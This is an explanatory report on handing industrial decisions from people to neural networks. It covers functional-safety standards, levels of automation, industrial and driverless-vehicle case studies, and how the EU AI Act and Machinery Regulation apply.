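# Handing industrial decisions from people to machines: safety and the missing standards

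## Machine decisions and the standards meant to govern them

In industry, a handover means letting a machine make all or part of a decision that a person used to make, such as whether a robot arm can move into a space or when a truck should brake. For decades, companies have handed such decisions to controllers that engineers program rule by rule. Increasingly, they hand them to neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Building programs by training them on data is called machine learning.

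Engineers have established ways of showing that a programmed controller is safe, and international standards set them out. Many of these methods and standards are missing for neural networks. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies study, reports that the international committee for AI standards has acknowledged that many current standards for safety-related systems do not directly consider machine learning, and that some forbid certain uses of it. Companies nevertheless use machine learning in robots, for sensing and coordinating movement, and in cars, for lane keeping, although general-purpose robots had reached few production lines when the study was written.

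### Programmed and trained behaviour

A beginner's guide by the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes international standards for electrical equipment, describes a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover that a worker has to lift to clean the blade (IEC (2004)). The machine's controller needs a single rule. When the cover rises by 5 mm or more, it must cut the power to the motor and apply the brake, so that the blade stops within one second. One engineer can write that rule and another can check it against the hazard. A technician can test it by lifting the cover and timing the blade. If the blade keeps turning, there are only a few places to look: the switch, the circuit, the code and the brake.

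A robot on the same floor might use a camera and a neural network to pick out the objects it should move. To train the network, people draw boxes around the things in a large collection of images and label each box, rather than writing rules for what a crate or a worker looks like. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's numerical parameters, which may number in the millions or billions, to reduce a "loss function", a measure of the network's errors on those images. The National Academies describe a possible accident in which a plant robot mistakes a worker for an object to be moved. An engineer investigating such an accident would not find a faulty rule, because the trained network is a very long list of numbers rather than a set of written rules.

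A network can also learn to rely on the wrong feature. Developers of a system for telling bears from dogs discovered that it relied on snow in the background. Such a network identifies bears in snow correctly, so the flaw can go unnoticed until someone tests it on a picture of a dog in the snow. A broader form of this problem is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a network was trained and those in which it is used. One drone controller, trained by trial and error, beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second, but human champions easily beat it on a slightly altered course. Distribution shift also occurs in factories. The National Academies describe a robot whose success at grasping objects drops drastically when the scene or the shape of its gripper changes.

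Still, the programmed controller is not the better choice for every job. Before deep learning (training networks of many layers), engineers had to design by hand the visual features a program looked for, and the results were poor. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, deep learning cut the error rate from 26 percent to less than 3 percent. For a task such as recognising people in a camera image, there may be no readable set of rules that works equally well.

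### Functional safety and the safety function

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that makes protective actions work, or fail in a predictable and safe way. The IEC guide defines it as the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. For example, a sensor in the windings of an electric motor can cut the power before the motor overheats. Heat-resistant insulation may protect against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to respond to anything.

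A safety function is an action meant to prevent or reduce harm, such as stopping the blade when the cover lifts. Engineers specify what each function must do and how dependably it must do it. For the blade, they get the figures of 5 mm and one second from a hazard analysis. They get the required dependability from a risk assessment, in which they consider how badly the blade could hurt someone (a bruise, or the loss of a hand) and how often people lift the cover. They express the result as a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades, each tied to a range of failure rates, with 4 the strictest. The blade's safety function in the guide is rated SIL 2.

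A dangerous failure is one that leaves people unprotected when they need the safety function. Erdmann (2008), in *How functional safety helps to save lives*, describes one at the Buncefield fuel depot in the United Kingdom. On 11 December 2005, a switch for detecting an overfull tank failed while workers were pumping in fuel. The fuel overflowed, turned to vapour and exploded, and the fire took four days to put out. Nobody died, but the accident damaged homes and forced residents to leave.

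According to the IEC, a safety function depends on every part it needs to work, including the sensor, the control logic, the communications, the final motor or valve, and any critical action by a human operator. If a company puts a neural network anywhere in that chain, even only to interpret a camera image, the reliability of the whole function depends on the network too.

### What the older standards take for granted

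The general standard for this work is IEC 61508, which covers the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems. Fowler, in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, calls it "probably the most widely accepted" generic standard in the field. Committees have adapted it for particular industries. The version for road vehicles is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

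The IEC guide says that programmable systems are usually too complex for anyone to determine every way they may fail, or to test everything they might do. IEC 61508 therefore relies heavily on how people build a system. They follow a life cycle from first concept to final disposal, and they use more rigorous techniques at higher SILs. Neural networks fit badly into this process at several points.

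The process starts from a written specification. Under IEC 61508, engineers must fully determine the safety requirements before they design the safety-related system, and for the blade they can do so in two sentences. For a camera system, the National Academies committee sees no clear way to specify that an image contains a car precisely enough to check a program against. A learned component has a set of training examples instead of a specification, and no set of examples covers every possible input. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, likewise warn that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not suit machine learning. Written specifications can also be wrong or incomplete, and the IEC lists both faults among the causes of dangerous failure. Still, a reviewer has a fair chance of noticing that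 a specification omits, say, the cleaning of the blade, whereas a gap in a million images is much harder to notice.

The process also relies on tracing. Under the traditional V-model, engineers turn requirements into a design and then into code, and then check the finished parts, and later the whole, against what they set out to build. A reviewer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it. With a large network, the tracing stops at the parameters, because nobody can inspect them for gaps and errors as they would code. Researchers have developed mathematical proofs that a network withstands certain small disturbances of its input, but the National Academies committee judges these proofs highly restrictive and unable to scale to large networks. Engineers are left with testing, which the IEC regards as essential but never complete.

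Certification applies to a system in a known state. IEC 61508 allows changes but treats modification as a controlled phase of the life cycle, and the guide mentions maintaining the "as designed" integrity of a system as one of the standard's uses. A network makes this harder in two ways. Where new things keep appearing, such as new kinds of vehicle, developers have to collect data on each one and retrain the network, so change becomes routine. A network that nobody touches can also grow less dependable because the site around it has changed. These problems matter less for a warehouse vehicle, which works in a reasonably predictable place, than for a self-driving car.

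### Method, standard and law

People who say that safety rules lag behind AI can mean that the methods, the standards or the laws are late. A method is a way for engineers to show that a system is safe, and a standard is a method they have agreed on. The law sets out what they must achieve. Any of these can be late while the others are ready, and the solution depends on which one it is.

Engineers do not yet have an adequate way to test novelty detectors, which raise an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. They currently hold back some unfamiliar examples and count how many the detector catches. The count is informative only if those examples resemble the surprises still to come, and the National Academies committee points out that nobody can test this before the system is in use. Developing a better method requires research, so a standards committee could not settle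 the matter by agreement.

In the early years of computer control, a common standard seems to have been late rather than missing. Easton (2024), in *How Functional Safety has and is impacting the modern world*, says that incidents with computer control systems prompted standards on programmable electronics. He lists documents from several bodies that came before IEC 61508, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 1987 to the International Society of Automation in 1995. Engineers in those years therefore had guidance from several sources but no common version.

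The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, already exists, but the standards that would tell companies how to comply with it are still to come. These standards concern high-risk AI systems, the classes of system on which the Act places its strictest product duties.

Standards are voluntary in principle, so a company may disregard IEC 61508 unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it to comply. Under European law, a product that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to meet the legal requirements. This "presumption of conformity" means that an authority that doubts the product must show that it falls short. A company that chooses another route must itself show that its product meets the requirements.

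According to the European Commission, the process for giving a standard this status starts with its formal request to the European standards bodies, which states the legal requirements the standard should cover. For the AI Act, the Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and robustness. Two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft the standards through a joint committee they set up in June 2021. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the text. After a standard is published, the Commission checks it against the Act and puts its reference forward for the Official Journal only if satisfied. A standard can therefore be published and widely used without conferring any presumption. The Commission expected the first of the AI standards to appear in 2026, followed by its own review.

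Europe prefers to reuse international standards where it can, but they do not always fit. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, helps an organisation set up a management system for AI. The Commission found that the standard's aims and definitions did not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new one.

### How long a standard takes

An international standard begins as a proposal, and the national standards bodies that make up ISO or the IEC vote on it. If the proposal passes, a working group of experts writes a committee draft. The national bodies comment on this draft, the group revises it, and the national bodies then vote and comment on a later draft. After any further changes and a final approval, the organisation publishes the standard. Individual engineers take part through their national body. In Britain, for instance, the 61508 Association, a cross-industry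 group, can nominate people to the subcommittee that follows IEC 61508.

The third edition of that standard is now going through these stages. According to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page, the committee draft has been out for comment, the draft for vote is due in early 2026, and publication is due in early 2027.

The start of work on a standard is harder to date than its publication, because the work grows out of earlier guidance and informal drafts. In June 1990, *An overview of IEC draft standard* (Bell and Smith, 1990) already described a draft of what became IEC 61508. The first part of the finished standard is dated December 1998 (IEC, 1998), so the work took at least eight and a half years. Easton speaks of more than two decades of work, which must include much that predates any IEC draft. *Introduction to IEC 61508* (Bell, 2005) mentions a revision in progress,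 which was published as the second edition in 2010.

| Standard | Known dates | Years |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, first edition | Draft in June 1990; first part in December 1998 | At least 8.5 |
| IEC 61508, second edition | Revision in progress in 2005; published in 2010 | About 5 at least |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Previous edition in 2010; expected in early 2027 | About 17 between editions |
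| ISO 26262, first edition | Published in November 2011 | No firm starting date |
| ISO 26262, second edition | Previous edition in November 2011; published in December 2018 | 7 between editions |
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | No firm starting date |

Drafting may not have filled all the years between two editions, but the whole gap matters to users. The first edition of ISO 26262 applied only to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg, and makers of heavy trucks had to wait seven years for an edition that included their vehicles. Industries with their own standard can also have to wait for the general one. Brazendale (1995) reported that work had recently begun on a version of IEC 61508 for process plants, which had to conform to a parent standard that was still being prepared.

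These intervals are long compared with the history of neural networks. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, two years before AlexNet, the network whose results on ImageNet helped make deep learning popular. ISO 21448, the most recent of the three standards, comes closest to the new problem because it deals with harm that occurs when nothing has broken. For example, the plant robot's network could mistake a worker for a crate even though the camera, processor and software all work exactly as built. An engineer looking for a fault would find none. ISO 21448 addresses this kind of risk, in which a system runs as intended but meets a situation beyond its capabilities. However, the standard covers only road vehicles.

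The delay continues after a standard is published, because engineers still have to adopt it. Fowler cites research on the transport sector which found that safety practice in some areas did not reflect even basic principles of IEC 61508.

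## Stating which decision is handed over, and how far

No one can judge whether a handover is safe without knowing which decision the company is handing over. "We use AI on our trucks" might mean that a network plans the routes, reads the labels on pallets or applies the brakes. A routing mistake usually costs money, but a braking mistake can kill someone. So the first task is to write down the decision, its inputs, the harm if it is wrong, the time available to correct it, and who can stop it.

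### The warehouse trucks

The running example in this report is an invented company, with invented figures. It has 200 driverless trucks that carry pallets around a warehouse. Each truck works 2,000 hours a year, or 400,000 truck-hours for the fleet. Staff on foot collect goods in the same aisles. A camera on each truck feeds a neural network that detects pedestrians, and a detection triggers the emergency brake. On the company's older trucks, a driver watched the aisle and braked.

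| Item | Entry for the trucks |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to apply the emergency brake because a pedestrian is in the truck's path |
| Inputs | Images from one forward camera |
| Harm if wrong | Missed pedestrian: serious injury or death. False detection: a sudden stop that may throw the load |
| Time to correct | About one second |
| Who can stop it | Anyone beside the truck, with its stop button; a supervisor, by radio |

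The figure of one second assumes that a truck travels at 2 metres per second and needs 1 metre to stop, and that someone steps out from behind a rack 3 metres ahead. The truck covers the first 2 metres in one second, and by then it must already be braking. The camera, the network and the brake must all respond within that second. A supervisor would have to notice a warning, look at the picture and press a button in the same time. Together, the last two rows of the table therefore show that some people can stop a truck, but none of them can be relied on to correct a missed pedestrian.

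The inputs row shows that the truck has no information about a person hidden behind a rack, so a better network would not help until that person comes into view. The harm row shows that the network can be wrong in two ways. It can miss a pedestrian, which is dangerous, or brake for a shadow, which usually is not. But if the truck brakes for shadows all day, someone will be tempted to turn the detector off.

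The company should also state the operating limits, meaning the conditions under which the system may decide. These trucks might be limited to indoor aisles, normal lighting and speeds of up to 2 metres per second. The loading yard outside would be beyond those limits, so a truck that drove there would be making a decision the company never agreed to hand over.

### Four levels of handover

A company can hand over the same decision to different degrees. At the lowest level, the machine advises and a person carries out the action. At the second, the machine acts after a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time, and at the highest, it acts alone. The upper two levels differ from the lower two in that the machine's choice goes ahead even if the person is asleep.

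Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a finer scale with ten levels. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) built it into a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. The two scales match fairly well.

| Level of handover | On the ten-level scale | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Offers no help |
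| Advises | 2 to 4 | Lists the options, narrows them down or suggests one |
| Acts after approval | 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person agrees |
| Acts unless vetoed | 6 | Gives a person a limited time to object, then acts |
| Acts alone | 7 to 10 | Acts, and tells people always, on request, when it chooses, or never |

The shorter scale is less detailed at the top, where the ten-level version separates machines by how much they report to people after acting. That difference would matter to someone investigating an accident. For someone deciding whether to allow a handover, the line between levels 5 and 6 matters more, because at level 6 the machine can act without approval if nobody objects.

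Parasuraman and colleagues also divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A company can automate each stage to a different level. In the warehouse, the truck performs all four without a person, but only the analysis is learned. The camera gathers the images, the network finds the pedestrian, and a fixed rule turns a detection into a command to the brake. An engineer who writes "the AI brakes the truck" hides the fact that the older methods can handle most of the chain.

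A veto lets a person prevent a particular action before it happens, so the machine must announce the action and wait. A stop button, which is easy to confuse with a veto, lets a person turn the machine off, usually after noticing that something has gone wrong. The warehouse supervisor has a stop button but no veto, so the trucks are at the highest level. Whether people can use a veto well is a separate, difficult problem.

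A high level of automation can be safer than a low one. The controller that stops the rotating blade when its cover lifts acts alone, and it would be much less safe if a person had to approve each stop. Requiring approval makes sense only if the person has time to consider the action and has information that the machine lacks.

### Plants that moved up the scale

Google was an early example of a company moving from one level to another, in the cooling of its data centres. In 2016 its AI laboratory DeepMind reported on neural networks that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, which staff then reviewed and applied. DeepMind's own figure for the saving was up to 40 percent of the energy used for cooling. By 2018 Google was letting the system apply the settings itself. Every five minutes the system took readings from thousands of sensors and chose the settings that it predicted would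 use the least energy within its safety limits. The data centre's own control system checked those settings before using them, and operators could take back control at any time. DeepMind then reported average savings of about 30 percent, again its own figure.

The best-documented case of AI control in a chemical plant is at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant in Japan, where a distillation column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Most of the plant already ran automatically, using standard feedback controllers and a more elaborate method called advanced process control. But operators still adjusted two valves on this column about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article produced with support from Yokogawa, which supplied the AI. They were trying to keep the liquid level steady while using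 as much waste heat as possible to save steam.

ENEOS and Yokogawa handed control of the valves to a program trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score based on the results. The designers choose how to calculate the score. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, calls this choice the key to the method and says the score should reflect what engineers know about controlling such processes.

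The companies trained the program on a simulator built from plant data, not on the real column. Engineers then examined its actions and sent it back for more training if they could not explain its behaviour or if the energy saving was unclear. For the next six months the program only gave advice. Operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the settings they accepted into the plant's control system. After that the program controlled the valves directly, within limits set by fixed rules. The plant kept its alarms and its interlocks, which automatically block or shut down equipment in a dangerous state. Operators could turn the program off and return to normal control.

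Control of the column moved from "advises" to "acts alone" on the scale of handover, skipping the stage in which a person can veto each adjustment. This was reasonable here because someone who has to decide every 15 minutes whether to veto an adjustment is still doing much of the old job, and the interlocks were there to deal with a dangerous setting whether or not anyone objected.

The first full test ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators working at their old pace would have adjusted the valves about 3,360 times in that period. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS says nobody had to take over and the column made no product outside its specification. The companies continued the trial after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) reported on almost a year of operation. The same trained model had kept working as outside temperatures varied by about 40°C between seasons, and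 after modifications to the plant. The program used 40 percent less steam than manual control. ENEOS then adopted it officially, and it has now run for more than four years.

According to a footnote in Yokogawa's announcement, the 40 percent saving is relative to the steam previously used to hold the liquid level, not the energy use of the whole plant. It comes from comparing a period under the program with earlier manual operation, and both companies had an interest in a good result. Still, a steady record of several years on a real column is much stronger evidence than a simulation.

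However, it is much stronger evidence about control than about protection. Sakura told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". If the program had chosen a dangerous setting, the rule-based limits or the interlocks should have caught it. Neither company's account includes how often they had to, and without that number nobody can tell how safe the program would have been by itself. ENEOS did not need to know, because it had handed over the valves but not the safety functions.

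### From a special project to a standard feature

The next large installation was at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, in the unit that uses amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. Several learned controllers work together there, each trained with the same algorithm as the one at ENEOS. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* describes a similar sequence, in which the controllers were trained on a simulator and then introduced gradually across parts of the unit, with the plant's interlocks left intact. In preliminary results, the unit used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less electricity. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* noted that a detailed evaluation was still under way.

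According to the magazine account, the controllers can also adapt to situations that were not in their training. Yokogawa more cautiously defines its AI as handling unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". The difference is important when someone writes down the operating limits, which would hardly matter if the controllers could handle anything. If they can handle only some unfamiliar situations, someone has to find out which ones.

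Yokogawa has since made learned control a standard part of its main product, CENTUM, a control system for whole plants. Its Japanese press release, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), announced that the AI functions would be included from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written summary that no person checked before publication, describes a control block that engineers install in the same controller as the ordinary feedback loops, and that operators follow from their usual screens. The same version of CENTUM includes a function that estimates a product's quality from temperatures, pressures and flows.

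The two functions are at different stages of the framework by Parasuraman and colleagues. The estimate is analysis, and an operator decides what to do with it. The control block chooses an action and carries it out. But a plant that installs the estimate as a measuring instrument can unintentionally hand over a decision if an engineer connects the estimate to an ordinary controller that adjusts a valve.

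At ENEOS the handover was a project with its own team, a simulator and six months of supervised advice. A plant that buys a block from a product catalogue does not get those steps with it. According to Le Fil IA, customers still have to train the model on a simulator and evaluate it before use, but each plant will decide how thoroughly to do so. A written statement of the decision being handed over matters more then, because there may be no project file recording what anyone intended.

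### Robots and driverless taxis

The valve controller at ENEOS has one narrow task. Much current robotics research instead aims to build robotic foundation models, each a single large network that can learn many tasks on many kinds of robot, often from spoken instructions or demonstrations. The National Academies found few general-purpose robots on production lines, and a later survey helps explain why.

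*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) sets out 149 criteria that a factory might apply to such a model, including safety, speed of response, perception and the cost of fitting it into a plant. The researchers checked 324 models that can handle objects against every criterion, making 48,276 judgments in all. They used a language model to help and compared its output with the judgments of experts. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and most did well in one area and poorly in others. Two of the three researchers work at Siemens, which sells factory automation and knows what its customers ask for. The survey assessed models rather than factories, so it does not show how many robots with learned control are at work.

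Kube and colleagues also rank ways of controlling robots by flexibility, from fixed movements up to a generalist that can take on new jobs from instructions. This ranking is independent of the level of handover. A welding robot that repeats one programmed movement acts alone all day, while a very flexible model might only suggest a grip to a human operator.

Flexibility makes the decision harder to write down. For the distillation column, "set these two valves" is a nearly complete description. If a worker tells a robot to clear a bench, the robot has to decide what counts as rubbish, how hard to grip it, where to put it and whether to wait for a hand to move. Nobody can list all of these choices in advance, so the company would have to rely more on operating limits that hold for every task, such as a maximum force, a maximum speed and a fenced area.

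Mistakes by such machines also cause harm more directly than mistakes by software. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it does not understand that the glass will slide. If a chatbot recommended the same thing, a person would have time to see the problem. The paper also cites several reports of industrial injuries rising after companies brought in AI-controlled robots. Injuries may have risen for other reasons, such as a faster pace of work, so the reports do not show that the learned control was at fault.

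Driverless taxis are the most familiar case of a machine acting alone near the public. Waymo began offering the public rides with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. A car can request help from remote staff to interpret a confusing scene, but the car does the driving. In 2025 Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of this driving with human drivers' records and reported fewer crashes that caused injuries. The cars drive only in areas that the company has chosen and mapped, so the result applies only to driving within those limits.

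An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows why "driving" is too broad a description of the decision being handed over. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was meant to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Braking for a pedestrian and moving after a crash are different decisions that need different inputs. Before moving, the taxi had to know where the pedestrian was, and because it had stopped, it could have waited for a person to check. Cruise could have let the taxi brake on its own but required a person's approval before it moved again.

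### Research inside AI laboratories

AI laboratories have been handing over part of their own work to AI, including decisions about what code to write and which experiments to run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human review of Claude's code had become the bottleneck.

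Where a change has to wait for a reviewer, the handover is at the level "acts after approval". Reviewers' time then limits how fast the company can make changes. To go faster, it can hire more reviewers, review less carefully or exempt some changes from review. Only hiring more reviewers leaves the handover as it was. Exempting a change moves it to a higher level of handover, and this can happen one exemption at a time without anyone writing it down.

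In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic went beyond code and estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. The growth is striking even if the ratings are rough. But the percentage doesn't show how far decisions were handed over, because supervision can mean approving every experiment or reading the results at the end.

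Other figures describe what the models can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses a test in which an AI system must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. The essay also cites METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. A laboratory can use such a system to suggest ideas or let it run a project overnight, so a high score is weak evidence of what the laboratory has handed over.

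Research allows more time than the warehouse does to correct a mistake. A reviewer can reject faulty code before anyone runs it, and a team can repeat a bad experiment. This is a good reason to let machines decide more in research, as long as mistakes stay inside the laboratory and someone eventually looks for them.

### Adoption in offices and on equipment

*The state of AI in 2026* (2026), published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, has the broadest recent figures on agents, which are AI systems that use tools and software to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Its survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations. Among respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling agents (had gone beyond trials), up from 27 percent a year earlier.

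The 595 respondents from large organisations in 2026 were not a random sample, and they reported on their own employers. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 40 percent would be about 4 points either way, so a rise of 13 points would probably be more than chance. "Scaling" is also ambiguous about whether the agents advise or act.

Most of this growth seems to be in office work. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives McKinsey's results by department, for organisations of all sizes:

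| Department | Respondents scaling agents |
|---|---|
| IT | 12% |
| Knowledge management | 11% |
| Software engineering | 10% |
| Manufacturing | 3% |

Manufacturing had the lowest share of any department, at 3 percent. Even that figure may include agents that order parts or write maintenance reports, so it does not measure how many machines are under learned control.

The survey may also miss important handovers. IDM quotes McKinsey's definition of agents as systems "based on foundation models", which are large networks trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. The controller at ENEOS learned to run one column on one simulator, so it would not seem to qualify, and neither would the pedestrian detector on the warehouse trucks. A company could therefore use neural networks to control valves and brakes and still correctly report in the survey that it had no agents.

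No survey comparable to McKinsey's covers physical equipment. The evidence is mainly individual cases, most of them described by the companies that sell or use the systems. Le Fil IA reports that Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems in over 100 countries since 1975. A standard feature might eventually reach that many plants, but each plant must still decide whether to let it move a valve.

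## Finding the laws and standards that apply, and what they omit

Once a company has written down the decision it wants to hand over, it needs to find out which rules apply. For the warehouse trucks, these are the general standard for functional safety, some newer documents on AI, and the EU's laws on machinery and AI, which changed in 2026. As of December 2026, none of them explains how to prove that a neural network misses pedestrians rarely enough.

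### IEC 61508 and artificial intelligence

Part 3 of IEC 61508 deals with software. Much of it consists of tables that grade each programming technique at each SIL, from "highly recommended" down to "not recommended". In the 2010 edition, these tables have one entry on AI, "artificial intelligence – fault correction". The technique has no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and is "not recommended" at SILs 2, 3 and 4.

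This entry concerns programs that diagnose and correct a system's own faults while the system is running. It does not cover the detector on the trucks, which looks for people. Engineers often read the entry as a ban on neural networks, but a developer may use a technique that is "not recommended" after writing down the reasons and agreeing on them with the assessor.

A larger problem is that the tables don't cover how to choose training data or how much testing a trained network needs. An assessor willing to approve the pedestrian detector at SIL 2 has little to check it against.

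The third edition, due in early 2027, can still change before its final approval, so it would be unwise to design a product around the draft's treatment of AI. The 2010 tables remain current until the new edition is published. A separate joint ISO and IEC committee on artificial intelligence is doing much of the detailed work on the subject.

### A report that informs and a specification in draft

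That committee prepared ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a 73-page document on functional safety that engineers usually call TR 5469. It covers three uses of AI, and this report has already described an example of each:

| Use of AI in TR 5469 | Example |
|---|---|
| Inside a safety function | The pedestrian detector that triggers the truck's brake |
| In control of equipment that a non-AI safety function protects | The valve controller at ENEOS, with the plant's interlocks behind it |
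| In designing or developing a safety function | A language model that writes code for a protective controller |

The TR in TR 5469 stands for technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements. A supplier can use the report but cannot comply with it, so a buyer gains little by asking for compliance in a contract.

The ISO/IEC report is still the most useful document for an engineer who has to apply IEC 61508 to a network today. One annex goes through how the software part of that standard applies to AI. Other chapters cover the familiar obstacles to checking a network, including the lack of a specification and distribution shift. The report also sorts AI technology into classes according to how far existing standards can cover it. ISO/IEC warn about networks that keep learning in use, because their behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. They concede in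 the introduction that there is limited information on how to specify, design and verify functionally safe AI systems.

The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and worked examples in Part 3. It will be a technical specification (TS), the form ISO and the IEC use when a subject needs requirements but is not settled enough for a full international standard. According to the project record for Part 3, the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Part 3 still needed revision and a further vote at that point. A committee draft is too likely to change for a buyer to demand compliance with it, as they could with a published specification.

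### New dates for the EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply two or three years later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July.

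Recital 2 gives lawmakers' reasons for delaying the law. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. They guide its interpretation but create no duties. The standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing products were all late, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected.

The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the delays as sixteen months for Annex III and twelve months for Annex I.

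Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, whether or not standards have been published, and advises companies not to count on another extension. If the standards are late again, the duties will still apply, and each company will have to find its own way to show that it meets them.

Under the European Union text, a supplier that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply can continue to sell that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The text does not specify whether retraining a network on new data counts as a significant change. A supplier that treats retraining as maintenance could therefore sell the same model for years without meeting the duties.

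### Which networks count as safety components

An AI system is high-risk if it is either a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that kind of product requires assessment by an outside body.

Under the amended Act, a component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

Recital 7 explains the purpose test. The provider (the company that develops the AI system or sells it under its own name) determines the system's purpose. A system meant solely for automation, performance optimisation, user assistance, service efficiency or convenience has no safety function. Read by itself, the recital seems to exclude most networks that run industrial processes. A controller like the one at ENEOS would fail the test because its purpose is to save steam and hold a liquid level.

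But recital 7 deals only with purpose, and the Omnibus left the failure test in the definition. The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, published in May 2026, show how that test might apply. Mondaq reports that they treat a program that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance as a safety component, even if its maker describes the purpose as efficiency, because its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. The guidelines predate the final text of the Omnibus and could still change, but the wording of the failure test has stayed the same.

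The failure test applies less clearly to a process controller with a conventional safety system behind it. One engineer could conclude that, with interlocks in place, the controller's failure endangers nobody. Another could reply that interlocks sometimes fail too, and that the test concerns the controller rather than the plant around it. The definition does not settle the point. The gas example somewhat supports the stricter reading, because gas appliances normally have their own protective devices. Even on that reading, the controller would be high-risk only if it belonged to a product on the Act's lists.

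The pedestrian detector on the driverless trucks is an easier case. Its purpose is to prevent injuries, and if it fails, no driver is there to brake. But on a forklift with a driver, a supplier might describe the same detector as user assistance, and could argue that if it fails, the driver is no worse off than one without it. Anyone who disagreed would have to argue that drivers come to rely on the detector and watch the aisle less closely.

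According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement has no effect on whether an AI system is high-risk under the draft guidelines, because it cannot change the system's purpose. A company therefore cannot avoid the high-risk class by having a person approve each action. The guidelines also treat linked AI systems with a combined high-risk purpose as one system, so splitting a decision among agents would not avoid that class either.

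### Machinery under its own law

Annex I of the AI Act divides the EU's product laws into two lists. The Act's duties apply directly to products in Section A, including lifts, toys and medical devices. Most of the Act does not apply to products in Section B, including cars and aircraft, and the EU instead writes similar requirements into each product's own law. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Driverless warehouse trucks are machinery, so their makers will find their requirements mainly in the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230.

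That regulation does not yet contain the AI Act's requirements, so the Omnibus requires the Commission to add them through a delegated act. This is a law that the Commission writes and that Parliament or the Council can block within two months, or four if the period is extended. The act must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

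The delegated act must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's duties begin for products in Section A. If the Commission adopts it shortly before then, manufacturers will have little time to redesign anything.

The intended benefit is that a manufacturer should not need one assessment for the AI component and another for the whole machine, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe. EUROGIP adds that the real effect depends on what the delegated act contains.

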